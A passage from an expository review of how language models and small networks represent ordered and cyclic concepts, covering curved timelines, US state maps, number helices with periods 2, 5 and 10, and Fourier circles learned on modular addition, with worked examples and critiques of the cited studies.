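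Diaconis and colleagues used the United States House of Representatives in 2005 as their example. For 401 members and 669 roll-call votes, they measured the distance d between two members as the share of votes on which they disagreed. Because small distances are more reliable than large ones, they converted each distance to 1 − exp(−d), which compresses the large values. The plot showed two horseshoes, one for each party. To explain them, they analysed an idealised party with members spaced evenly on a line from left to right. The eigenvectors were approximately sines and cosines with non-integer frequencies. The paper's two conditions on the frequencies match those in Proposition 3 with σ set to 2, apart from a change of units.

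In the House study, the researchers applied the compression themselves, whereas in word embeddings it is already in the text, because co-occurrence levels off for distant years. The bend in the embeddings is therefore a property of the vectors, not an artefact of plotting them.

A bent curve, even one that nearly closes, is no evidence that a concept is cyclic. The circular arrangement of years that Engels and colleagues found in GPT-2 is an open loop seen in two components. Eigenvalues are a weak test for telling a ring from an open sequence. In theory, only a ring has them in equal pairs, but in Storan and colleagues' text8 data the first two eigenvalues differ by a factor of 1.36 for the months and only 1.24 for the invented century. A better test is to compare the ends of the sequence in the Gram matrix, where December and January have a high dot product but the first and last years of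 a long sequence do not.

### A map of the United States

Places vary in two dimensions and rarely lie on a regular grid, so no formula gives their eigenvectors. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues assumed that co-occurrence depends only on the distance d between the states' centres, measured roughly in degrees. They set the entries of M* to 10 exp(−d/20) and computed the eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the map, like long waves, and the later ones vary faster.

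The researchers found similar patterns in Wikipedia word embeddings, in the vectors of EmbeddingGemma and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B. For Gemma, they left out the strongest component because it mainly separated states whose names take two tokens, such as New York, from the others. They chose the numbers 10 and 20 by eye, but report that other choices give qualitatively similar patterns. This makes the result robust but less informative, because many kernels that fall with distance would produce slow waves across a map. The comparison supports the idea that distance governs the layout, but it doesn't establish how co-occurrence depends on distance.

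In simulations with a 31 by 31 grid of points, the embedding was a curved sheet. It reproduced the grid accurately at the centre but distorted it at the edges. Its cross-sections were horseshoe-shaped, like the embedding of a single sequence.

### How a linear probe reads a curved timeline

Linear probes like those of Gurnee and Tegmark can read dates, latitudes and longitudes from curved vectors because a sum of waves can reproduce a straight line. On the interval from −1 to 1,

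x = (2/π)[sin(πx) − ½ sin(2πx) + ⅓ sin(3πx) − …]

If the embedding contains the sine waves as separate coordinates, a probe can estimate the year or place with just a weighted sum of them. Each additional wave makes the estimate more precise.

Proposition 4 limits the error when the probe uses only the r largest components. Let ε² be the squared error divided by the variance of the true coordinates. For a concept with one dimension and many values, the best probe satisfies

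ε² ≤ 12/(π²(r − 1))

The bound shrinks in proportion to r^(−1/D), where r is the number of components and D is the number of dimensions. Halving the bound takes about twice as many components for a timeline (D = 1) and about four times as many for a map (D = 2).

To test this, Karkada and colleagues used word embeddings for the years from 1900 to 2020. In each of 100 trials, they trained a probe on 60 randomly chosen years and tested it on the rest. They report that the training error fell at the predicted rate as they added components. The error on the other years peaked at 60 components, when the probe had as many weights as training examples and could fit them perfectly. A penalty on large weights removed the peak.

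The agreement is less direct than it seems, because the proof of Proposition 4 assumes a ring and the years have open ends. The coordinate is harder to reconstruct on a ring because it jumps from its highest value to its lowest where the ring closes, and smooth waves reproduce jumps poorly, so ten components still leave about 11% of the variance unexplained. In the invented century, which has open ends, component 1 alone accounts for 83% of the variance in the year, and components 1, 3 and 5 together account for 98%. With an exact exponential kernel and open ends, the error should therefore fall faster than the bound guarantees.

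Either way, the result explains why simple methods recover order from curved vectors. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) recovered meaningful chronological and spatial structure by projecting the output vectors of embedding models, without training a probe.

### Distance along the curve

Straight-line distance levels off, so it is a poor guide to how many years separate two distant dates. Modell and colleagues propose that distance along the curve is a better guide. They assume the one-to-one match between values and vector directions, and also that the cosine similarity of two nearby vectors is a smooth, decreasing function g of the squared distance d² between their values.

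If two values of the concept are a distance d apart, their vectors have length 1 and cosine similarity g(d²), so the squared distance between the vectors is 2 − 2g(d²). For small d, g(d²) is close to 1 + g′(0)d², so the vectors are about √(−2g′(0)) · d apart. Adding up many small steps gives the paper's Theorem 1, which says that the length of any path on the curve is √(−2g′(0)) times the length of the corresponding path through the concept. The assumption about similarity has to hold only for nearby values, so the theorem applies even where the similarities of distant values are uninformative.

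Modell and colleagues tested this on colours and dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, and on the years of the twentieth century in layer 7 of GPT-2 small. They estimated distances along each curve by joining every vector to its nearest neighbours and measuring the shortest routes through the resulting network. The lengths of the routes between days of the year had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of days between them, counted the shorter way round. The researchers considered the match only weakly plausible for colours, which formed a rough loop in the order of the colour wheel.

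GPT-2's representations of years were in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99, but recent years were further apart. Modell and colleagues therefore replaced each year with log(2019 − year), using 2019 because GPT-2 was released that year, and the correlation between distances rose to 0.99. On this scale, the decade from 1989 to 1999 is more than four times as long as the decade from 1900 to 1910. They chose the logarithm after the plain scale had failed, so it fits these years well, but the high correlation does not confirm a prediction.

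The uneven spacing conflicts with strict translation symmetry, under which every pair of neighbouring years would be equally far apart. The two studies used different models and different processing, so both findings could be correct. Texts may also distinguish recent years more finely than distant ones, which would break the symmetry in the counts as well.

Modell and colleagues do not explain why similarity falls with distance, but they do suggest why a curved layout might be useful. If the curve extends into more dimensions, the next layer of a network can compute more functions of a value, such as its square, by simple weighting. This usefulness does not explain where the similarities come from, and their theorem takes them as given. Karkada and colleagues' theory can supply them, since its kernel determines the similarity of any two years.

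The two accounts are not fully consistent, however. An exponential kernel has a sharp peak at zero, and near it the squared distance grows in proportion to d instead of d². In the invented century, each one-year step is therefore almost at a right angle to the one before. If the points were packed more and more closely, the path between two dates would grow without limit, and Theorem 1 would not apply. Keeping only the slowest waves removes the problem, because a sum of a few waves is smooth. This may partly explain why Modell and colleagues usually had to project their text embeddings onto a few components before the distances matched. Their own explanation is that similarity within a model depends on more than position on a simple timeline or colour wheel.

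### Ordered values that do not form a smooth curve

All these arguments require similarity to fall steadily with distance, but it need not do so for every ordered concept. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) examined several ordered quantities in two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-4B, including the nesting depth of a bracket, the column of a table cell and the order of magnitude of a number. They averaged the activations for each value and counted the principal components needed to capture 90% of the variance between the averages.

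For bracket depth and table columns, one component was enough in the middle and later layers. An exponential kernel would need more, because its first component would explain at most about 62% of the variance for the nine to eleven values in question. For brackets, the averages also suggest something simpler than a timeline. In the smaller Gemma model, depth 0 had its own direction, while depths 2 to 10 were nearly indistinguishable by cosine similarity.

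Orders of magnitude needed four or five components, and the averages showed no clear progression from small numbers to large ones. A linear probe still partly recovered the magnitude, with an R² between 0.54 and 0.69 on held-out examples.

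## Why do number representations repeat every 2, 5 and 10?

Language models arrange the vectors for whole numbers partly by size, which by itself might produce an open curve like that of the years. They also give similar vectors to numbers with the same last digit, such as 7, 17 and 27, even though whole numbers have an order but no cycle. This is surprising because many models read each small number as a single token, so nothing in the input shows that 17 and 27 share a digit.

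### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for repeating patterns in how GPT-J, an open language model with six billion parameters, represents numbers. They ran it on 360 consecutive numbers, recorded the activations after the first layer and applied a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves of different periods. The waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out. For the numbers from 0 to 99, the first principal component of the activations also rose almost linearly. When the researchers included larger numbers, this component jumped at 100, so three-digit numbers seem to be arranged separately.

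As a formula, the generalised helix is

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

Here h(a) is the activation for the number a, and the periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C, which the researchers found by regression, gives each of the nine functions a direction in activation space. The first function contributes a straight line, and each later pair contributes a circle. A line and one circle together make an ordinary helix, like a coiled spring. On the circle with period 10, adding 1 to a moves the point 36 degrees, so 7, 17 and 27 share a position. With period 2, the circle reduces to two points, one for even numbers and one for odd, because sin(πa) is zero for every whole number.

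The periods 2, 5 and 10 came from the spectrum, but the researchers chose the period 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. The spectrum also depended on the sample size. With 361 numbers instead of 360, the peak at period 2 disappeared, probably because 360 is divisible by 2 and 361 is not.

Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by intervention. They gave GPT-J a sum, replaced the first number's activation with the helix's approximation of a different number's activation, and measured how much the score of the new correct answer rose. At the best layer, it rose by 7.21 on average, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the other number's real activation. An approximation using the top nine principal components raised it by only 6.13, although no other nine directions capture more of the variance. This suggests that the helix captures the part of the activation that matters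 for addition.

Nine functions could fit many patterns by chance, so the researchers ran two checks. A helix fitted to 80% of the numbers still beat the principal components on the remaining 20%. When they shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting, the resulting helix had no useful effect.

However, the helix probably does not capture all the structure in GPT-J's number vectors, because the principal components did better than the helix on three other tasks: dividing by 5 and rounding down, multiplying by 1.5, and solving x − a = 0.

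Kantamneni and Tegmark also suggest why a line alone would not be enough. They fitted a line to GPT-J's vectors for 0 to 99 with an R² of 0.997 and added numbers by adding their positions along it. For sums up to 100, this gave the right answer less than 20% of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time. Over this range, an R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of about 1.6, enough to confuse a number with its neighbours. The circles separate neighbouring numbers much more clearly.

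Other studies have found periodic number representations in many models. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports wave-like patterns in most of the embeddings it surveys; OLMo 2 32B is the one clear exception. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) finds that probes built from sine waves also work for numbers inside ordinary sentences, in six models from three families. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports clear signals at periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 in Llama activations for sums.

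*Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024) trained circular probes to read each digit separately. The probes recovered every number in the validation set from the best layer of Mistral 7B. In Llama 3 8B, probes trained on numerals identified up to 68.6% of the number words from "zero" to "fifty", so the pattern does not depend entirely on how the number is written.

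### Why text favours these periods

Any quantity that depends only on a number's last digit repeats every ten numbers, so it can be written as a sum of waves with periods of 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2, which complete one, two, three, four and five cycles in ten numbers. *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found peaks at periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of GPT-2 XL.

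Zhou and colleagues also trained a GPT-2 XL from scratch on addition problems alone. Its number embeddings had no such peaks, and it reached 94.4% accuracy, compared with 99.7% for a model trained first on ordinary text. The difference was larger for GPT-2 small, which reached 54% when trained from scratch but 100% in all five runs when given fixed number embeddings from a model trained on text. Training on ordinary text had therefore given the embeddings a useful structure that training on these addition problems did not.

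The periods come partly from how often people write each number. In December 2004, Dorogovtsev, Mendes and Oliveira used a search engine to count the web pages containing each number up to 100,000 (*Frequency of occurrence of numbers in the World Wide Web*). They found regularly spaced peaks. Numbers ending in 0 were far more common than others, and multiples of 5 were also frequent. *Zero-Ending Prices, Cognitive Convenience, and Price Rigidity* (2022) reports that a 2021 Google search for 100 returned about 25 billion results, compared with about 8 billion for 99 and about 4 billion for 101.

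An invented example shows how this produces peaks in a spectrum. Suppose numbers ending in 0 are five times as common, and numbers ending in 5 twice as common, as numbers with any other last digit. Subtracting the usual level of 1 leaves an excess of 4 at the digit 0 and 1 at the digit 5. For waves that complete an even number of cycles in ten numbers, the two excesses add up to 5. For an odd number of cycles, they partly cancel and leave 3. The spectrum therefore has peaks at all five periods (10, 5, 10/3, 2.5 and 2) and at no others. But how common a number is doesn't indicate whether it ends in 3 or 7, since both endings are equally common.

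### Spikes and separable remainders

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) distinguish between two properties that earlier work often treated as one. The first is a Fourier spike, which is a peak in the frequency spectrum of the number embeddings. The second is the success of a mod-T probe, a linear classifier that predicts the remainder when a number is divided by T (for T = 10, the last digit). If the probe succeeds, numbers with the same remainder occupy their own region of the embedding space.

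To measure the first property, let e(n) be the embedding of n, for the N numbers from 0 to N − 1. The strength of the wave that completes ν cycles per number is

F_ν = (1/√N) Σ e(n) exp(−2πiνn)

The total power at period T, Φ_T, is the sum of ‖F_ν‖² over the frequencies 1/T, 2/T, …, (T − 1)/T. For T = 10, the sum includes all five periods listed above.

Theorem 1 connects the two properties. Fu and colleagues group the numbers by their remainder when divided by T and average the embeddings in each group. They show that Φ_T/N is the mean squared distance of these group averages from the overall average. If Φ_T is zero, all the group averages are the same, and no linear probe can classify every number correctly. Reading the remainder reliably therefore requires some power at period T.

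The theorem's further claim, that no linear probe can beat chance without this power, is too strong for classifiers that do not compare averages. Suppose 0, 2 and 4 lie at −1, −1 and 2 on a line, while 1, 3 and 5 lie at 1, 1 and −2. Both groups average zero, so Φ₂ is zero, yet labelling negative positions "even" and positive ones "odd" classifies four of the six numbers correctly.

The second half of the theorem states that power at period T does not guarantee a working probe, however large it is. The proof places each number on a single line at

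e(n) = A·r + B·m

where r is the remainder and m is the number of complete groups of T below n. For T = 10, these are the units digit and the tens digit of a two-digit number, so 37 has r = 7 and m = 3. The following table sets A to 1 and uses the numbers from 0 to 99:

| B | Position of 37 | Positions of numbers ending in 7 | Best possible accuracy on the last digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.03 | 7.00 to 7.09 | 100% |
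| 5 | 22 | 7, 12, 17, …, 52 | 19% |
| 10 | 37 | 7, 17, 27, …, 97 | 19% |

Φ₁₀ is 825 in every row, because the tens digit shifts all ten group averages by the same amount. But a linear classifier can only cut the line into ten intervals, one for each digit. When B is small, each interval contains exactly the numbers with one last digit, but when B is 5 or 10, the digits are too mixed along the line for any ten intervals to separate them. With a thousand numbers instead of a hundred, the best accuracy falls to 10.9%, close to the 10% expected by chance.

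The bottom row is the ordinary number line, where e(n) = n. Its spectrum would show no spike at period 10, because the neighbouring frequencies have similar power. The theorem therefore concerns the amount of power, which is not quite the same as a visible spike. With B = 5, however, the wave of period 10 has about four times the power of its neighbours, so the spike is visible even though the probe is almost useless.

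The example depends on the units and tens sharing one axis. If they had separate axes, a probe could ignore the tens and read the units perfectly. In general, a probe's success depends on how far apart the group averages are compared with the spread inside each group, in the directions the probe can use. A frequency spectrum sums power over all directions, so it discards this information.

### What the training text contributes

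Fu and colleagues found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every existing model they examined, including GPT-2, Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3, and in older word embeddings such as GloVe. Raw number frequencies, with no model involved, had the same spikes.

To find out what makes remainders separable, the researchers trained models with about 300 million parameters from scratch on roughly 10 billion tokens of educational web text, changing one aspect of the data in each experiment. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 100 for perfect classification. A kappa of 85.4 for the last digit corresponds to an accuracy of about 87%.

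| Change to the training | Kappa for the last digit |
|---|---|
| None | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers can interact | 77.2 |
| Context limited to 64 tokens | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers can interact | 53.0 |
| Each number isolated from all others | 45.0 |
| Context limited to two tokens | 40.6 |
| Numbers swapped between texts | 28.8 |
| Every number resampled at random | about 0 |

In the isolation experiments, the researchers left the text unchanged but divided each sequence into segments that could not exchange information. When each segment contained one number, the model could learn only from the words around that number, but the probe still identified about half of the last digits. So the surrounding words must carry information about the digits, much as "ski" carries information about December.

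The researchers kept the words in each text but replaced its numbers with a run of numbers from elsewhere, so the numbers still followed one another naturally but no longer matched the surrounding words. Some separability remained, so relations between numbers also help. The original score reflects these relations, the relations between numbers and words, and the use of a longer context.

Random resampling drew each number independently from the overall distribution. This preserved how often each number occurred but removed its relations with words and other numbers. The spikes remained, but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. Number frequency alone is therefore enough to produce the spikes but not to separate the remainders.

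The co-occurrence theory that explains the months does not fully explain this result. After random resampling, the words near a number no longer depend on which number it is, so all numbers have the same row in M* apart from sampling noise. If the embedding depended only on M*, all numbers would have the same vector and there would be no spikes. Frequency must therefore affect the embedding in some other way. It may do so because these models use the same vectors to predict the next token, so common numbers need vectors that generally give them higher scores.

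Co-occurrence statistics still explain part of the separability. Two classical methods based on them, word2vec and a version of pointwise mutual information, reached kappas of 29.3 and 27.1 on the same text. But the transformer scored higher than both even when its input contained only one number at a time, so the simple co-occurrence counts that explain the month circle do not explain everything it learns about numbers.

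### Architecture and optimiser

Different networks can also develop different geometry from the same text. Fu and colleagues compared the transformer with three recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time: two recent designs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, and an older one, the long short-term memory network (LSTM). They trained all but the LSTM with each of two optimisers (rules for adjusting the weights), Muon and AdamW.

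| Network | Kappa with Muon | Kappa with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | not reported | about 0 |

The LSTM had a larger spike at period 10 than the transformer, but its probe scores stayed at chance for every divisor. Its spectrum closely resembled that of the raw number frequencies, which suggests it had learned little about numbers beyond how common they are. Reducing the LSTM from twelve layers to four made no difference.

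Adding residual connections, shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer, raised the LSTM's kappa to 39 for the last digit and 85 for odd versus even. They also made the spread within each group much more uniform across directions. This fits the theorem, since the original LSTM had strong periodic power but its remainder groups overlapped in the directions that mattered for telling them apart.

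### Which remainders can be read

In the original transformer, kappa was 96.1 for remainders after division by 2, 85.4 for 10, 63.5 for 5 and 34.9 for 4. It stayed near chance for 3, 7 and 9. The score for 5 is lower than the score for 10, even though the last digit determines both remainders, because a linear probe for 5 has to place numbers ending in 3 and 8 in the same region, and these are on opposite sides of the circle with period 10.

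Some larger models also score well for 3, 7 or 9. In eight existing models with between 124 million and 671 billion parameters, the scores for 2, 5 and 10 were almost perfect. Llama 3 8B also scored 99.8 for division by 3, although it remained at chance for 7. DeepSeek-V3, the largest, reached 84.4 for 7 and 92.0 for 9. The popularity of round numbers cannot explain the high scores for 3, 7 and 9, because it does not favour one remainder over another for those divisors.

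Separable remainders may also help models learn arithmetic. Fu and colleagues taught addition to the model trained on the original text and the model trained on randomly resampled numbers. The first learned faster, but resampling had also removed every other relation between numbers, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of separable remainders.

### Learning numbers from addition alone

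The repeating patterns may also have sources other than text. Fu and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on addition problems and found that the resulting number representations depended on how the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, divided the numbers.

With numbers of up to nine digits, each token held at most three digits. Both optimisers produced sharp spikes and nearly perfect probes for 2, 5 and 10. This is because each output token is a sum that wraps around at 1,000, even though ordinary addition does not. In 456,789 + 111,321 = 568,110, for example, the last tokens add up to 789 + 321 = 1,110, so the model must output 110 and carry 1.

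The researchers used numbers of up to three digits and only sums up to 999, so every number and answer fitted into a single token and no sum wrapped around. The spectra now varied between optimisers and between random starting points, and the probes stayed near chance. Only one of the two AdamW runs eventually learned to solve new problems. The spectra and probe results agree with Zhou and colleagues' finding that GPT-2 XL had no spikes after training on single-token addition alone.

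Another comparison used two tokenizers for six-digit addition. The model learned the spikes and separable remainders when each token held up to three digits, but not when most numbers were single tokens. The sums were the same, so this is good evidence that tokenization matters. However, the second tokenizer needs up to a million number tokens instead of a thousand, so the model also sees each token less often.

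Periods that divide 1,000 are natural candidates because the numbers wrap at 1,000, but the wrapping does not fully explain why 2, 5 and 10 emerge. Fu and colleagues argue that the task increases Φ₁₀₀₀ and therefore the power at shorter periods that divide 1,000. But for a thousand numbers, Φ₁₀₀₀ includes every frequency except zero, so it is large for any set of well-separated vectors, whichever of those frequencies hold most of the power.

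### Changing the base

If the periods come from the number system, then changing the base should change them. Fu and colleagues tested this by training models on six-digit addition in three bases. Probes for periods 2, 5 and 10 were perfectly accurate in base 10, as were probes for 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. In base 16, the spikes appeared at arbitrary frequencies and the probes performed at chance.

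One proposed explanation for these periods uses the Chinese remainder theorem. If a base is the product of two factors with no common divisor greater than 1, the remainder after dividing a number by the base is equivalent to the pair of remainders after dividing it by each factor. In base 10, for example, 7 corresponds to a remainder of 1 after division by 2 and 2 after division by 5. To add two numbers, a network can add their remainders for each factor separately and combine the results. Base 15 splits into 3 and 5 in the same way, but 16 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 and has no such split.

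The results are consistent with this explanation but do not test it. Only one of the three bases lacks a split, so some other property of base 16 could be responsible. The theorem also does not rule out partial shortcuts. In base 16, the parity of a sum's last digit depends only on the parities of the two last digits being added, so a network could have learned that rule. Small networks trained on addition modulo 113 do learn periodic representations, even though 113 is prime and cannot be split. A proper test would compare several bases that split, such as 12 and 14, with several that do not, such as 9, 11 and 13.

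### What a frequency plot can support

A spike at period 10 in a language model's number embeddings is weak evidence about what the model has learned, because a list of word frequencies has the same spike. Finding similar spikes in many models adds little evidence, since all of them learn from text in which round numbers are common. Researchers need at least a probe that works on numbers it wasn't trained on to claim that a model represents the last digit, and they also need an intervention to claim that the model uses it.

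The number helix meets this standard for addition in GPT-J, because the evidence that its periods matter comes from replacing activations. The frequency plot only suggested which periods to try. A study that plotted only the LSTM's spectrum would have found a strong periodic pattern and might have wrongly concluded that the network organised numbers by their last digit.

Fu and colleagues leave open whether weekdays and months show the same gap between spikes and separability. However, the evidence for the month circle comes from the months' positions and dot products rather than a frequency plot. Months that overlapped or appeared in the wrong order would have been visible in that evidence.

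## Why does training on modular addition produce circles?

Small networks also learn circles when they train only on modular addition, where sums wrap around at a fixed number p. Every number is equally common in this task, and the input doesn't show the order of the numbers, so word counts can't explain the circles. The explanation must lie in the task, the network or the training method.

### The algorithm in a small transformer

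In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. The network received two numbers and an equals sign, and had to output the remainder when the sum of the numbers is divided by 113. Each number was entered as a one-hot vector, a list of 113 entries with a single 1 and the rest 0, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes before 6. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answered all the training pairs correctly but failed on the unseen ones. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this late generalisation grokking.

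The trained network calculated in three steps:

1. The embedding turns a into the pair cos(2πka/113), sin(2πka/113) for a few whole numbers k, and does the same for b. Each k places the numbers on a circle.
2. The attention and hidden layers multiply these values and combine the products, following the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. The result is the position of a + b on each circle.
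3. For every candidate answer c, the output layer computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) and forms a weighted sum over the different values of k.

The cosine is 1 when c is the right remainder and smaller for every other c. The network needs no extra step to wrap the sum around, because a full turn leads back to the same point.

The number k is the frequency of the wave, and this network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The numbers 0 to 112 don't appear in their usual order on any of these circles. At frequency 14, for example, adding 8 moves a point by 112/113 of a turn, so the neighbours of 0 are 8 and 105.

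Several checks support this reconstruction. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the output scores. In 433 of the 512 hidden neurons, a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance. When the researchers kept only the ten directions in the hidden layer's output that carry the five sine and cosine pairs, the network's loss (the error that training minimises) fell by half. Removing those directions made the network do worse than random guessing.

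The circles are not specific to transformers. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports the same algorithm in a recurrent network. Its interventions on the weights show that accuracy depends on the frequencies. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the task to sums of several numbers and finds cosine-shaped attention weights in a one-layer transformer that adds four numbers modulo 31.

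### Why one circle is not enough

One circle would be enough to give the right answer the highest score, but only by a small amount. Take p = 7, which has three frequencies, since 4, 5 and 6 produce the same waves as 3, 2 and 1. For 3 + 6, the right answer is 2. The table shows the scores of the right answer and of wrong answers at each distance from it, counted the shorter way round:

| Frequency | Right answer | 1 away | 2 away | 3 away |
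|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 |
| Sum | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With any one frequency, the right answer scores only 0.38 higher than the next-best answer. But the next-best answer is different for each frequency, so adding the frequencies removes the near-ties. With all three, the right answer scores 3 and the next-best scores −0.5, a gap of 3.5, or about 1.17 per frequency. Making a single circle three times as strong would give a gap of only 1.13.

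The difference is much larger for p = 113. With one frequency, the right answer scores about 0.0015 higher than its nearest rival. If the transformer's five frequencies had equal weights, the strongest rival would be 16 away from the right answer and would score 2.6, compared with 5 for the right answer. The gap per frequency would be 0.48, nearly half the gap per frequency that all 56 frequencies could achieve together.

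This explains why a network that uses circles benefits from having several, but not why training produces circles at all. The transformer could already answer the training pairs correctly because it had memorised them.

### The largest margin

The gap in the example is called a margin, which is the score of the right answer minus the highest score of any wrong answer. A network's overall margin is its smallest margin on any input. Scaling up all the weights would increase this margin without changing any answers, so to compare networks fairly, we have to keep the total size of the weights fixed. *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (Morwani, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proved that, with this restriction, one type of network must use Fourier modes to reach the largest possible margin.

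The network has one hidden layer, and its neurons square their input. Each neuron adds a weight for the first number to a weight for the second, squares the sum, and multiplies the result by a weight for each candidate answer:

(u_a + v_b)² · w_c

Squaring u_a + v_b produces the term 2u_a v_b, which provides the products in the trigonometric identities. Doubling all of a neuron's weights multiplies its output by eight, so Morwani and colleagues measure total weight using the cube of the length of each neuron's weight vector.

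The proof first replaces the best wrong answer with the average of all wrong answers. This can only overstate the margin, but it lets us calculate each neuron's contribution separately. That contribution is a sum over frequencies, and each term is the product of the strengths of u, v and w at that frequency. Because three strengths are multiplied, a neuron contributes most when it uses only one frequency. If it split its squared weight equally between two, each product would be 0.35 times the single-frequency value, and their total would be 0.71 times that value.

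The average gap is the same at every frequency. In the example with p = 7, the wrong scores always average −0.17, so the average gap is 1.17. The smallest gap cannot exceed the average, and it equals the average only if all wrong answers have the same score, which requires using every frequency with equal weight.

The theorem applies when p is a prime greater than 2 and the network has at least 4(p − 1) neurons, which is 24 for p = 7 and 448 for p = 113. Every network with the largest margin consists of single-frequency neurons that together cover all (p − 1)/2 frequencies. Other weights can solve the task perfectly without any such pattern, but with a smaller margin.

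Trained networks came close to this prediction. In networks with squaring neurons and a matching penalty on the weights, nearly every neuron ended up with one frequency. In networks with ReLU neurons (which replace negative inputs with zero) and a standard penalty, the strongest frequency accounted for about 90% of a typical neuron's power.

The theorem describes the best solution as the weight penalty approaches zero, and it assumes that the training data includes all p² sums. It does not prove that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps, reaches this solution. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied also differs from this solution, since it used only 5 of 56 frequencies.

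The number of frequencies a network uses seems to depend on the type of network. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) reports that every frequency carried useful information in its networks with one hidden layer. In its one-layer transformers for p = 113, only 7 to 13 frequencies did so when accuracy on unseen pairs reached 50%. Maximum margin is therefore a good explanation of why neurons specialise in single waves, but it doesn't explain how many waves a transformer uses.

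### Learning one frequency at a time

In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) calculate how the weights change during training in two-layer networks whose weights start close to zero. A neuron with tiny weights hardly affects the output, and its weights change direction much faster than they grow. It therefore first turns towards whatever would most reduce the current error. It then grows until it starts to affect the output, at which point the loss drops sharply. The neurons that are still small then turn towards whatever would most reduce the remaining error. The loss therefore falls in steps, with one sharp drop for each new feature.

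For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues again use squaring neurons but allow more general inputs. They choose a list x of p numbers, represent the number a by shifting x a places around a cycle, and train the network to output x shifted by a + b places. If x contains a single 1 and the rest zeros, this is the one-hot input, apart from a constant they subtract.

A small neuron provably turns towards a single wave, at the frequency that is strongest in x. It can then grow at a rate proportional to the cube of that strength, so a wave half as strong grows eight times more slowly from the same starting size. Once a group of neurons has learned the strongest frequency, the remaining error no longer contains it, and the next strongest takes its place.

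In an experiment with p = 20, the list x combined three waves that completed 1, 3 and 5 cycles, with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the waves from strongest to weakest, and its 18 neurons divided into groups with one frequency each. According to the paper's formula, learning the first wave removes 76% of the initial loss, the second 19% and the third 5%.

This account of how training proceeds is compatible with margin maximisation, which describes the solution that training reaches. Both depend on a product of three strengths that favours neurons using a single frequency. The account of training also has gaps. Kunin and colleagues assume that all neurons of one frequency become active together, and they prove only for a much simpler network that their approximation matches gradient descent.

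### Circles as a special case

A third account starts from the symmetry of the task. Numbers under modular addition form a group, which is a set with an associative rule for combining any two elements, where every combination can be undone. The ways to shuffle five cards also form a group, since one shuffle followed by another is itself a shuffle.

A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element, so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. The irreducible representations are the smallest building blocks of all representations. For addition modulo an odd prime, they consist of one set of 2 × 2 rotation matrices for each frequency, plus a trivial representation that assigns 1 to every number. In each set, the matrices for 0, 1, 2 and so on rotate a point by successive multiples of the same angle, which moves it around a circle.

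Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied networks trained on group operations in general. They found that the networks map a and b to matrices R(a) and R(b), multiply them, and give each candidate c the score

tr(R(a) R(b) R(c⁻¹))

where c⁻¹ is the element that undoes c, and the trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The score is highest when c is the right answer. A rotation by an angle φ has trace 2 cos φ, so for modular addition the score becomes 2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), the formula from the small transformer multiplied by 2.

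Morwani and colleagues prove a matching result for a class of groups that includes the shuffles of up to five objects. In a maximum-margin network, each neuron uses one non-trivial irreducible representation, and the network as a whole uses every such representation. For shuffles of five objects, most of these representations consist of matrices between 4 × 4 and 6 × 6. Symmetry alone therefore does not produce circles, which appear when the task is cyclic.

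Modular multiplication is a sharper test because it uses the same numbers as addition. When p is prime, the nonzero numbers form a cycle under multiplication. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and then 1 again. To multiply two numbers, you can add their positions in this list, counting from 0. For example, 2 is at position 2 and 6 is at position 3, so their product is at position 5. The number there is 5, which is the remainder when 2 × 6 = 12 is divided by 7.

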